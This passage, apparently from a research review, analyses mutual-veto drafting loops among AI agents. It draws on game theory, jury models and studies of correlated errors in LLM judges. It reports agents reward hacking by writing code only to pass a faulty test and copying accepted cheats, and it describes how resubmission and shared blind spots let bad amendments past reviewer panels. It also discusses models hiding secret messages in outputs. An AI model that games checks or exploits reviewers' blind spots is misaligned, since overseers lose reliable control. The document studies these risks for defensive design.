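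With the best of three prompts, the agents agreed after 4.8 rounds on average. They needed 7.5 rounds when the model wrote only one candidate and 41.8 when it wrote a random sentence, which suggests that well-aimed proposals greatly shorten the search. However, the process stopped once a majority had formed, and the simulated agents judged sentences by the same numerical distance that the mediator used to choose them. Real reviewers would be less predictable. Even in this simulation, some runs didn't finish within 10,000 rounds when the agents accepted only improvements on the status quo and groups had to move together.

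*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) describes a program that looks ahead as it writes a statement. For each person, a language model estimates how well each possible next word fits that person's opinion. The program explores several continuations and looks for the statement with the best fit for the person it fits least. By this measure it did better than other methods, including the Habermas Machine, which writes complete statements and then has people criticise and rank them. Blair and Larson also warn that when a model is asked to write a fair compromise, its output determines which points are emphasised, which gives it some of the power of an agenda setter.

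Several other systems revise a text after people respond to it. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) describes groups of three to five people who criticise a model's draft before it writes a new one. In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a model drafted joint statements for Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, and the statements were revised until a group with members from all sides considered them fair. In *From Divergence to Consensus* (2025), ChatGPT 4.0 won agreement with its first proposal in 50 cases, while two other models sometimes needed four or five rounds. These processes stop once a text is approved, so they don't show whether there was another version that everyone would have preferred.

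Agreement between language models is weak evidence that a deal is Pareto optimal. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), models negotiated as buyers and sellers. They agreed easily, but Claude reached a Pareto optimal deal only 21.2 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 14.5 percent.

*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) is the closest test of a large amendment under mutual veto. Pairs of people negotiated the sale of a web domain by text chat. GPT-4.1 then interviewed each person in private and wrote a complete replacement for their agreement, which took effect only if both accepted it. Raiffa proposed this procedure in 1985. Both people accepted the replacement in 65 of the 75 pairs, one person refused it in nine pairs, and both refused it in one.

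The model left the price alone in 73 cases, where any change would have harmed one side. Instead it added terms on issues such as payment timing and the domain transfer. Only 12 of the 75 original agreements had any such terms. People who received a proposal rated their final agreement 5.64 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.90 in a control group that kept its original agreements.

Yang and Nyarko contrast this with an earlier website where only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal improved it. The software there used preferences people had stated before negotiating, and the pairs had to reopen the negotiation to gain anything. The new result comes from a single scenario with low stakes, and the extra attention of an interview may have raised the ratings. The model also made only one proposal to each pair, so nobody knows whether a second would have passed.

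### Amendments to prose

The basic problem in these experiments also arises in prose wherever several clauses work only in combination. The figures don't carry over, because a paragraph has no gradient and real clauses don't have random values.

Limiting the number of words in an amendment is a poor way to keep steps small. Deleting "not" changes one word but may reverse a policy, while replacing a technical term throughout a document may change a hundred words but hardly affect the meaning. In the incident policy, the useful amendment changes only the definition and the deadline, but it has to change both.

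Whole rewrites have drawbacks too. They take longer to review, they give every reviewer more to object to, and a reviewer may miss a harmful change among thirty harmless ones. As a compromise, a panel could begin with single-clause amendments and, when these run out, let proposers change groups of clauses that depend on one another. Definitions often connect many clauses in this way. Following Robu and Klein's method, the panel could prepare one complete version of the policy with the narrow definition and another with the broad one, and compare them only when both are finished.

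Starting from several first drafts can also help. If first drafts in the example with identical reviewers fall at random between −1.5 and 1.5, each has a 47.5 percent chance of leading to the lower peak. With five independent drafts, the chance that all of them lead there is 2.4 percent. But drafts from the same language model are unlikely to be independent, so all five might start on the lower peak's side of the valley.

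## Strategic vetoes and hidden information

The stopping theorem assumes that a reviewer vetoes only changes that would leave it worse off. Players in Chen and Ordeshook's game sometimes veto other changes too, but they know each other's preferences. When reviewers have preferences or evidence that the others can't see, the proposer can infer something about them from a veto, and a reviewer may use a veto to mislead the proposer.

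### Holding out

A reviewer holds out when it rejects a change it likes in order to get a better one. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) gives the example of President Obama, who ended one veto message by promising to sign the bill if Congress sent it back with his concerns addressed.

Suppose the testing panel has a draft of 16 weeks and two rounds left. A, whose ideal is 4 weeks, makes both offers, and B accepts anything A might propose. A doesn't know whether C is strict, with an ideal of 14 weeks, or flexible, with an ideal of 10, but thinks there is a 30 percent chance that C is flexible. An accepted offer ends the talks. If C vetoes both offers, the draft stands.

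In the last round A offers 12 weeks, the fewest that a strict C accepts, and is certain to gain 4 weeks. Offering 4 weeks would gain A 12 weeks if C is flexible and nothing otherwise, an average of 3.6 weeks.

Suppose A opens with 6 weeks. A flexible C prefers this to the draft, since 6 weeks is 4 weeks from C's ideal and the draft is 6 weeks from it. But if C vetoes 6 weeks, A will offer 12, which is only 2 weeks from C's ideal. So C vetoes, and the panel ends at 12 weeks, although all three reviewers would have preferred 10. The loop has stopped at a draft that isn't Pareto optimal, which couldn't happen with truthful reviewers and a full search.

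A can prevent this by opening with a higher number. An offer of x weeks, between 4 and 10, gains a flexible C x − 4, and waiting for 12 gains it 4. If C's discount factor is δ, it accepts when

x ≥ 4 + 4δ.

When nothing is lost by waiting, δ is 1 and A must offer 8 weeks. If delay reduces the value of a deal by 10 percent, 7.6 weeks is enough. If there is also a 10 percent chance that the talks break down and leave the draft at 16 weeks, the effective discount factor falls to 0.81 and the offer to 7.24 weeks. If breakdown is certain, C accepts 4 weeks.

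A designer could therefore discourage holding out by penalizing delay or by sometimes ending the talks at random. These measures also harm panels where C really is strict and refuses the opening offer honestly. With a 10 percent chance of breakdown, one such panel in ten keeps the 16-week draft even though everyone would have accepted 12 weeks.

### Threats and repeated offers

A reviewer can also threaten a veto before anybody makes an offer. *Veto Threats* (Matthews, 1989) models this with a "chooser" whose preferences are hidden. The chooser speaks, a proposer makes one offer, and the chooser accepts or vetoes it. The model has only two kinds of equilibrium, one where the talk changes nothing and one where the chooser in effect sends one of two messages, "go ahead" or "I might veto". The proposer responds to the first message with its own favourite outcome and to the second with a compromise.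 More precise messages wouldn't be credible, because the chooser would exaggerate to bring the offer closer to its ideal.

Choosers veto only the compromise, which Matthews calls ironic. A chooser says "go ahead" only if it is willing to accept the proposer's favourite, but some choosers who threaten a veto find even the compromise unacceptable. For example, if A responds to C's threat by offering 12 weeks, a C with an ideal of 15 still refuses, because it accepts nothing below 14.

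Ali and colleagues model a proposer that can keep making offers indefinitely. In some equilibria, the proposer gives way quickly to a patient reviewer, because each refusal suggests that the proposer has asked for too much. The reviewer then gets roughly its ideal unless that ideal is extreme. Economists call this pattern Coasian, after Ronald Coase's argument that a monopolist who can keep cutting its price ends up with little power over buyers.

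In other equilibria, the proposer does almost as well as if it could commit to a series of offers in advance. It does this by "leapfrogging", or starting with a modest offer that only the more reluctant kind of reviewer accepts.

Suppose the draft is 16 weeks, A's ideal is 4, and C's ideal is either 11 or 9. If C's ideal is 11, it accepts nothing below 6. If A opens with 4, a patient C whose ideal is 9 refuses and waits for 6. So A opens with about 14 instead and plans to offer 4 from then on. If C's ideal is 11, it accepts 14 because it likes 4 less than the draft. If C's ideal is 9, it has no reason to accept 14, since 14 and 4 are both 5 weeks from its ideal. By refusing, C reveals that its ideal is 9, and A can then insist on 4. This plan is better for A than offering 6 at once only if A is more than 80 percent sure that C's ideal is 9.

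Which equilibrium occurs depends on what both sides expect, and Ali and colleagues describe these expectations as norms. If the norm favours the reviewer, the proposer can be worse off than if it could make only one take-it-or-leave-it offer.

### Why a juror may ignore a private doubt

Hidden information also causes trouble among reviewers who want the same thing, because each may have noticed something different. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) shows this for juries and challenges the common belief that requiring unanimity protects innocent defendants.

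In a simple version of their model, a defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. Each of n jurors privately sees evidence that points to the truth with probability p. All want to convict if the probability of guilt is above a threshold t. They vote at the same time without talking, and a single vote against conviction acquits, just as a single veto blocks an amendment.

One juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. Suppose the others follow their own evidence. A juror whose evidence points to innocence should then reason that, if this vote matters, the other n − 1 jurors all saw evidence of guilt. The one piece of evidence for innocence cancels one of those, so the probability of guilt is

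pⁿ⁻² / (pⁿ⁻² + (1 − p)ⁿ⁻²).

With twelve jurors, this is more than 99.9999 percent when p = 0.8 and still 98 percent when p = 0.6. The juror therefore votes to convict despite a private doubt.

If every juror did this, their votes would carry no information, so nobody could learn anything from the others' willingness to convict. In equilibrium, jurors who saw evidence of innocence vote to convict only some of the time. The probability s that they do so must leave them indifferent, which gives

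s = (p − k(1 − p)) / (kp − (1 − p)), where k = (tp / ((1 − t)(1 − p)))^(1/(n − 1)).

Here k is the probability that a juror votes to convict a guilty defendant divided by the probability that a juror votes to convict an innocent one. With n = 12, p = 0.8 and t = 0.9, k is 1.385 and s is 0.576. Each juror votes to convict an innocent defendant with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.576 = 0.661, so the chance that all twelve vote to convict is 0.661¹², or 0.7 percent.

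| Twelve jurors, p = 0.8, t = 0.9 | Innocent convicted | Guilty acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, each follows own evidence | 1 in 244 million | 93.1% |
| Unanimity, strategic voting, no talk | 0.69% | 65.5% |
| Seven votes convict, no talk | 0.39% | 1.9% |

Strategic jurors convict the innocent and acquit the guilty more often under unanimity than under a rule that convicts on seven votes. Under the seven-vote rule, a juror's vote matters only when the other eleven split six to five in favour of conviction. The evidence is then so evenly balanced that the juror should vote according to their own piece of it, so honest voting is an equilibrium.

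Under unanimity, a larger jury is more likely to convict an innocent defendant. The chance rises from 0.53 percent with six jurors to 0.69 percent with twelve, and approaches 0.84 percent as the jury keeps growing.

In a drafting loop, the corresponding mistake is for a reviewer to find a possible flaw in an amendment but let it pass, assuming the other reviewers would have noticed a real one. People seem to reason like this. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested groups of three and six. Under unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction against their own evidence. The model explained these individual votes well but predicted the groups' decisions less accurately.

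### Mistrials and discussion

Unlike the jury in this model, a real jury in a serious criminal case in 49 American states must be unanimous to acquit as well as to convict, and otherwise it hangs (Povilonis 2026). In *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, Coughlan (2000) added the possibility of a mistrial to the model and found that, under fairly general conditions, it is then an equilibrium for jurors to vote on their own evidence.

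If a split vote causes a mistrial, a juror's vote affects the outcome when the other eleven all vote to convict or all vote to acquit. If p = 0.8, a juror who saw evidence of innocence is four times as likely to face eleven votes for acquittal as eleven for conviction, so it makes sense to vote to acquit unless a mistrial is much worse when the defendant is guilty than when the defendant is innocent. Jurors who vote honestly but can't talk to each other would almost never reach a wrong verdict, but they would reach a verdict in only about 7 percent of trials.

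The drafting loop is closer to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, because a single refusal keeps the old draft. To add the equivalent of a mistrial, a designer would have to discard an amendment only when every reviewer rejects it and send it back for more evidence when reviewers disagree.

Coughlan's other addition, a nonbinding straw poll before the real vote, applies more directly to the loop. If jurors all have the same threshold, nobody gains by lying in the poll, so each reports what they saw and then votes on the combined evidence. In the example with twelve jurors, they convict when at least seven pieces of evidence point to guilt. The error rates fall to 0.39 and 1.9 percent, the same as under the seven-vote rule, even though the formal vote is unanimous.

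*Deliberative Voting* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2006) generalises the point by allowing any form of discussion. If members can talk freely before they vote, every threshold rule short of unanimity has the same set of possible equilibrium outcomes. Members can agree on a decision while they talk and then all vote for it, and no single vote can change the result. Under unanimity a single vote can change it, so fewer outcomes are possible. The theorem doesn't predict which outcome a group will reach, and two groups under the same rule may well reach different ones.

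Laboratory evidence largely supports the idea that discussion matters more than the voting rule. *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity. Without discussion, the rules produced clearly different decisions, roughly as theory predicts. With free discussion, the differences shrank and decisions improved under all three rules. Participants usually revealed their evidence truthfully, even in groups with conflicting interests. In a later experiment where communication was costly, the differences between rules returned, and participants kept communicating a lot only under unanimity.

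Unanimity doesn't always slow groups down. Gerardi and Yariv cite an experiment by Blinder and Morgan in which groups solved a statistical problem and a monetary policy puzzle. Groups that needed unanimity took about as long as those that needed a majority.

### How a veto makes it safer to hide evidence

Discussion helps only if people are honest. Coughlan found that full honesty breaks down under every voting rule if jurors have different thresholds and know it. In *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules*, Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005) found that when jurors are unsure of each other's thresholds, full honesty is possible under majority rule but not under unanimity.

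Their example has three jurors. A cautious juror convicts only if all three pieces of evidence point to guilt, and a juror with a lenient standard of proof convicts if at least one does. Suppose each juror is equally likely to be either kind and p = 0.8. A lenient juror has seen evidence of innocence and considers reporting evidence of guilt in the straw poll.

Under unanimity, this lie changes the verdict only if both other jurors saw evidence of guilt and at least one of them is cautious, which happens 12 percent of the time. The lenient juror wants a conviction in all these cases. If the others turn out to have seen evidence of innocence, the lenient juror can still vote to acquit, so lying carries no risk.

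Under majority rule, the juror does better to report honestly, because the same lie is more likely to backfire than to help. The lie produces a conviction the juror wants if the other two are cautious and both saw evidence of guilt, which has a probability of 4 percent. It backfires if the other two are lenient and both saw evidence of innocence, which has a probability of 13 percent. The false report would then lead them to convict a defendant whom nobody would convict on the true evidence, and the liar couldn't stop them.

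Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove that full disclosure under a unanimity rule is an equilibrium only if the members always agree on what to do once they have all the evidence. This contradicts the common intuition that people share the most when everyone has to be convinced. The theorem assumes that everyone agrees which way each piece of evidence points. This assumption strengthens the negative result, since people who interpret evidence differently would find sharing even harder.

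In a drafting loop, a reviewer that wants the amendment to pass is the most likely to conceal something. If it finds a small fault, it can keep quiet so that stricter reviewers accept, and it can still veto the amendment if they report something worse. However, the theorem concerns claims that nobody can check. Reviewers that can all run the same tests on a piece of code can hide much less from each other.

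Austen-Smith and Feddersen conclude that making members declare their biases before a debate discourages them from sharing evidence, because members who disagree will share everything they know only if there is some uncertainty about their biases. Showing every agent the others' instructions makes it harder for them to bluff about their preferences, but may also make them less candid about what they have found.

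These results rule out full disclosure, but reviewers may still share part of what they know. In *Communication and Voting With Double-Sided Information* (2003), Doraszelski, Gerardi and Squintani study two voters with private preferences and find that a voter whose evidence conflicts with their preference votes with the evidence only if the other voter's message confirms it. How much members can share also depends on the kind of evidence. In *Consistency and Communication in Committees* (2013), Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement model evidence that can be more or less consistent and find that members with different preferences can then pool all of it, which Coughlan's model doesn't allow.

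### Vetoes on trying something new

Sometimes no reviewer has the evidence yet, and the only way to get it is to try the change. *Policy Experimentation in Committees* (Anesi and Bowen, 2021) models a committee that chooses in each period between a safe policy and a risky reform, and can learn the reform's value only by using it.

A veto can block a trial that would raise the agents' combined expected value. In an invented example, two reviewers, A and B, could try a new checking procedure over the next ten months. The old one is worth 2 a month to each of them. The new one has an even chance of working. If it works, it is worth 5 a month to A and nothing to B. If it doesn't, it is worth nothing to either, and both agree to drop it after a month. Trying it would raise their combined expected value from 40 to 43. But A would veto a return to the old procedure if the new one worked, so B's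 own expected value would fall from 20 to 9, and B therefore vetoes the trial.

A could win B's consent by promising to pay B 2.2 a month if the procedure works, and A would still gain. If the rules limit payments to 1 a month, B refuses. An expiry date on the trial would protect B from having to keep the new procedure, but B could then refuse to renew it even if it worked.

Anesi and Bowen find that without redistribution, committees almost always experiment inefficiently. If nobody has a veto, even a little redistribution makes optimal experimentation possible, though not certain. If some members have vetoes, optimal experimentation requires enough redistribution to compensate them. In Anesi and Bowen's proof for unanimity, each member can secure at least the value of the safe policy by rejecting every proposal, so no agreement can give a member less. They conclude that veto rights obstruct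 experimentation more than limits on redistribution do.

### Reviewers with the same aim

Holding out, bluffing, hiding evidence and blocking useful trials all require reviewers that have different goals. A panel whose agents each represent a different interest is therefore exposed to all four, while copies of one model that judge every draft by the same standard have no incentive to do any of them.

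The jury problem affects even jurors who agree completely about when to convict. It arises when they vote without knowing what the others saw and treat the others' approval as evidence. Agents with the same aim can avoid it by reporting their findings to each other before voting.

Agents can have the same aim and still differ in how much evidence they require. Suppose twelve reviewers all want to accept an amendment only if it is safe, and each one's test is right 80 percent of the time. The amendment passes seven tests and fails five. If it was equally likely to be safe or unsafe beforehand, the chance that it is safe is now 94 percent. A reviewer that requires 90 percent accepts it, and one that requires 95 percent vetoes it. If the first reviewer's test was one of the five failures, that reviewer could falsely report a pass. The others would then count eight passes and put the chance at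 99.6 percent, and the stricter reviewer would accept.

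## Shared blind spots and repeated resubmission

Reviewers that share an aim and report everything they find can still let a harmful amendment through if none of them notices the harm. This is more likely when they tend to miss the same things, and when they review many amendments, since each one is another chance for an error to pass.

### The veto as an error filter

Suppose each of five reviewers catches 70 percent of bad amendments. A bad amendment passes only if all five miss it. If their misses are independent, meaning that one reviewer's miss makes another's no more likely, the probability of this is

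0.3⁵ = 0.00243,

or 0.24 percent. If all five have the same blind spots, they miss the same 30 percent, and the panel catches no more than one reviewer would.

Most real panels probably fall in between. Suppose one bad amendment in ten has a fault that no reviewer can see, and each reviewer independently misses 22 percent of the other bad amendments. Each reviewer still catches 70 percent of bad amendments overall, but a panel of any size lets at least 10 percent through. The last column of the table assumes that each reviewer also wrongly rejects 5 percent of good amendments, independently of the others.

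| Reviewers | Bad amendments passed, independent misses | Bad passed, one in ten invisible to all | Bad passed, identical blind spots | Good amendments blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 5% |
| 2 | 9% | 14% | 30% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 10% | 30% | 23% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 10% | 30% | 40% |

The veto also keeps errors in the draft when it blocks corrections. A panel of ten blocks 40 percent of them. Resubmitting a correction helps if the wrong rejections are random, since a panel of five would block the same correction twice in a row only 5 percent of the time. Resubmission doesn't help if a reviewer misreads the correction the same way each time.

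A shared blind spot makes an error hard to remove once it is in the draft, because reviewers that can't see it have no reason to prefer the corrected text.

### How often language models err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. When both were wrong, more accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even if they came from different companies. These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't measure how often two models get the same question wrong.

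In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured the similarity of 130 models, correcting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One Qwen model marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test. In a drafting loop, a reviewer may be similarly lenient towards a proposer built on the same model.

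Later studies measured whole panels. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. Researchers often summarise such a panel by its effective size,

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With ρ = 0.39, the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones.

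Effective size measures how precise the average vote is. It doesn't show how often every reviewer errs at once, which is what a veto depends on. All nine judges on Kohli's panel were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When all nine gave the same verdict, it was right 90.9 percent of the time. The items included many that people disagree about, so unanimous verdicts may be right more often on clear-cut questions.

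*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports the test closest to a reviewer's task, in which judges chose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56. When one of them was wrong, another was also wrong 64 percent of the time, 7.7 times the rate expected from independent judges. A second judge would therefore catch only about a third of the first one's errors. Some of the overlap arises because certain comparisons are hard for all strong models, but the veto still fails on those comparisons.

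Choosing models from different companies may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between three Gemini models (0.40). *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a larger difference, 0.34 between model families and 0.53 within them, but its 21 judge configurations were worth only 2.6 independent votes.

Hossain and colleagues found nearly independent errors, with a correlation of 0.07, when they paired leading models with much smaller ones. But a few weak judges do much more damage under a veto than under a majority vote. The small models were right about 66 percent of the time, so if they are equally likely to reject a good amendment and accept a bad one, each one alone would block about a third of good amendments.

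### What repeated submission does

A filter that passes 0.24 percent of bad amendments seems safe until it has to judge hundreds of them. The probability that at least one of 500 bad amendments passes is

1 − (1 − 0.00243)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.70.

This assumes that reviewers are independent and that each attempt is a new amendment with the same chance of passing. If one bad amendment in ten has a flaw that no reviewer can see, a dozen new ones give a 72 percent chance that at least one passes. Resubmitting the same amendment unchanged achieves nothing if each reviewer always gives the same text the same verdict, but it works as well as writing a new one if verdicts vary by chance.

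This conflicts with the search for a stopping point, which may take about 300 failed proposals. If all 300 are bad amendments, there is a 52 percent chance that at least one gets past the five independent reviewers.

The problem grows as the draft improves, because good amendments become rarer. The five reviewers pass 77 percent of good amendments and 0.24 percent of bad ones. The share of accepted amendments that are bad is therefore 0.3 percent if half of all proposals are good, 24 percent if one in a hundred is, and 76 percent if one in a thousand is.

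Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a general formula for systems that generate N candidates and submit one that a verifier accepts. Let s be the probability that a candidate is accepted and a the probability that it is both correct and accepted. The probability of submitting a correct answer is then

(a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

More candidates make it more likely that something passes, but they can't raise the chance that the result is correct above a/s, the share of accepted candidates that are correct. If one candidate in a hundred is correct, this limit is 76 percent for the five reviewers. Adding judges may not raise it much. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges.

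An answer that passes after many failed attempts also deserves more suspicion than one that passes on the first. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) explains that models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later acceptances come mostly from hard tasks, where an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found the same pattern when human experts rechecked accepted answers.

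Proposers that learn from earlier verdicts make the problem worse. If they discover a kind of fault that no reviewer notices, they can repeat it, and the pass rate for their bad amendments may approach 100 percent. They needn't intend any harm, because keeping whatever passes and building on it has the same effect.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, tested this with a language model that proposed changes to a program for classifying forest cover. Over 200 rounds, they used the same set of examples to decide which changes to keep. Under the existing methods they compared, up to 20.7 percent of the accepted changes brought no real improvement. Their own method tells the proposer only which change won, if any, and requires stronger evidence as rounds and acceptances accumulate. It accepted no false improvements, and its final program was within 0.04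 percentage points of the best alternative.

A drafting loop can't easily copy this, since language models' verdicts don't come with a reliable measure of statistical evidence. Hiding the reasons for a veto would make it harder for a proposer to learn which faults the reviewers look for, but also harder to repair a good idea.

### Repeated checking with regeneration

Some systems use resubmission deliberately. Watts and Sokol describe one in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, which they call repeated checking with regeneration. A generator writes an answer, and n copies of a language model each approve or reject it. If fewer than k approve, the generator starts again without using the rejected answer. Setting k equal to n gives every checker a veto, but no draft is in force until one passes.

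Let b be the share of generated answers that are bad, and let a_b and a_g be the probabilities that one checker approves a bad or a good answer. If all n checkers must approve, the share of accepted answers that are bad is

b·a_bⁿ / (b·a_bⁿ + (1 − b)·a_gⁿ).

In one test, a scripted user insisted on a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, and GPT-4o-mini ended up with a wrong answer 62 percent of the time. With six checkers, 15.6 percent of accepted answers were wrong. In another test, a customer-service bot's rate of revealing a password fell from 22 to 3.2 percent of responses. Watts and Sokol say they required four approvals out of six, but their formula reproduces their predictions only if three are required.

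Checkers approved 73 percent of right answers to the mathematics problem and 21 percent of wrong ones. By the formula, requiring all six to approve would cut wrong answers to below 0.1 percent of those accepted, but the generator would have to write about 17 answers for each one accepted.

This formula treats all bad answers as equally easy to spot. Suppose instead that one wrong answer in a hundred is so plausible that each checker approves it 95 percent of the time. With six checkers and a veto, 7.5 percent of accepted answers are wrong. With twenty checkers, 76 percent are, because the plausible wrong answer passes all twenty checks far more often than a right one does. Watts and Sokol prove that failures can fall exponentially as more resources go into checking, but only if checkers approve some safe answer more often than any unsafe one. They acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this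 condition when the number of possible answers is enormous.

### Misleading messages

Reviewers with different blind spots can still err together if they all read the same misleading message. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, had six open-weight models judge whether items from six datasets were safe. Each model judged an item alone and then again after reading a message from six simulated peers, who either all gave the wrong answer or all abstained. The panel flagged an item as unsafe if at least four models did.

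| Harmless items flagged as unsafe | Average reviewer | Majority of the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| After peers abstain | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| After peers wrongly say "unsafe" | 87.5% | 100% |

One item was a question about the best way to gut a fish. All six models classified it as safe when judging alone and as unsafe after receiving the misleading message.

A flag corresponds to a veto in the drafting loop. After the misleading message, at least four models flagged every harmless item, so a single-veto rule would have blocked every one of those items. The rule would also have done badly when the peers abstained. The majority then flagged fewer items than the average reviewer, whereas a single-veto rule blocks at least as many items as the most suspicious reviewer flags. In three of the datasets, OLMo-2-7B flagged every item after the peers abstained, so its vetoes alone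 would have blocked everything.

Milder pressure would widen the gap between majority vote and veto. If six reviewers each independently flagged 20 percent of harmless items by mistake, a majority would flag 1.7 percent of those items, while a veto by any one reviewer would block 74 percent.

A veto offers more protection against a message that calls something harmful safe, because every reviewer has to believe it. Hu and Qu's models were also harder to persuade that something was safe. When a message contradicted a model's verdict, the model switched to "unsafe" 75 percent of the time but to "safe" only 17 percent of the time. At least with models like these, false claims of danger therefore threaten a drafting loop more than false reassurance does.

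The six models were fairly small and the peers' messages were scripted, so the exact rates may not apply to current panels. In a smaller test of OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-mini wrongly switched to "unsafe" on 12 to 58 percent of items, depending on the dataset. Telling a model to think independently is an unreliable remedy. It restored 44 percent of the changed verdicts in the one model where Hu and Qu could measure the effect.

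It is probably safer to have reviewers record their verdicts before they see anyone else's, and then share what they found. A designer can compare the verdicts from before and after the discussion and look closely at any reviewer that changed its verdict without new evidence.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Proposers also influence one another if they can read a shared record of earlier amendments. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. Their instructions were to report any task they couldn't complete as specified, and not to write code just to pass a test. In teams with a shared record, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

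Rejecting a cheat didn't stop others from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. At that approval rate, about 120 attempts give an even chance that at least one cheat gets through. Once the record shows an accepted cheat, most of the agents that read it may copy it.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. No submission in these networks was marked as accepted, so agents did not need to see that a cheat had been accepted before copying it.

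Warnings from honest agents worked best before a cheat had been accepted. When the record contained one cheater and the cheat had no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 after one warning and to 2 after a second. In a separate experiment, 82 percent of agents still cheated after a warning if the record marked the earlier cheat as accepted, compared with 20 percent if it had no label.

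Most of these experiments used only GPT-5.6-luna, and the results differed between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The task also created a stronger than usual incentive to cheat, because honest code could never pass. A drafting loop comes close to this when reviewers keep vetoing honest amendments. Removing rejected amendments from the proposers' record might help, but Vaid leaves this for future research. Removing them would also make it harder for honest proposers to learn from earlier failures.

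### Consensus sampling

A reviewer that sees only the finished output can't detect some harms, such as a secret message that a model has hidden in an ordinary-looking image. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a method that compares how likely several models are to produce an output instead of asking them to judge it. The designer chooses s, the number of models assumed to be safe, and R, the maximum number of tries.

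1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it write an output.
2. Calculate the probability that each model would have written exactly that output.
3. Divide the average of the s smallest probabilities by the average of all k.
4. Accept the output with a probability equal to this ratio.
5. If the output fails, try again. After R failures, abstain.

Suppose s is 2 and three models assign an output probabilities of 0.010, 0.012 and 0.200. The output's chance of acceptance is 0.011/0.074, or 15 percent. If the third probability were 0.011, the chance would be 95 percent. An output that only one model is likely to write is therefore rarely accepted.

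When s is 1, the method resembles mutual veto because any model can block an output by giving it zero probability. One hostile model can therefore force the system to abstain every time. With a larger s, no single model can do this.

Kalai and colleagues prove that the probability of an unsafe output is at most R times the average probability for the s safest models. If two safe models each produce something unsafe once in a million requests and R is 20, the limit is 20 in a million. The designer doesn't need to know which models are safe or define "unsafe". But if the supposedly safe models share a dangerous tendency, their average risk is already high, so the limit is too high to offer much protection.

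The probability of abstaining is (1 − Z)ᴿ, where Z is found by averaging the s smallest probabilities the models assign to each possible output, then summing these averages over all outputs. Z is large when the models tend to write the same things. Kalai and colleagues give an example with three models in which the two safe ones overlap by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The system then abstains at most 0.9ᴿ of the time, or 12 percent for R = 20. Raising R to 50 lowers this to 0.5 percent but makes the limit on risk 2.5 times as high.

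In a small experiment with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a credit card number in its images. Picking a source at random would have produced such an image a third of the time. Consensus sampling never produced one. It abstained on 37 percent of prompts with R = 1 and on none with R = 4.

The system might almost always abstain on long texts, because even two safe models rarely assign similar probabilities to the same paragraph. The method is better suited to yes-or-no decisions and short, tightly specified answers. A later variant in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) tracks acceptance probabilities after failed attempts and tries to identify the unsafe models.

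Abstaining, like a veto, is safe only if the default is safe. The guarantee also covers only one request at a time, so a limit of 20 in a million per request becomes 1 percent over 500 requests.

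## How panels of language models behave

No known experiment has had language models amend a text under mutual veto until no acceptable amendments remain. But researchers have tested parts of the process separately, and one recent study gave three agents a veto over a fixed set of plans. Results differ so much between models that one model's results are a poor guide to another's.

### Panels with no stake in the answer

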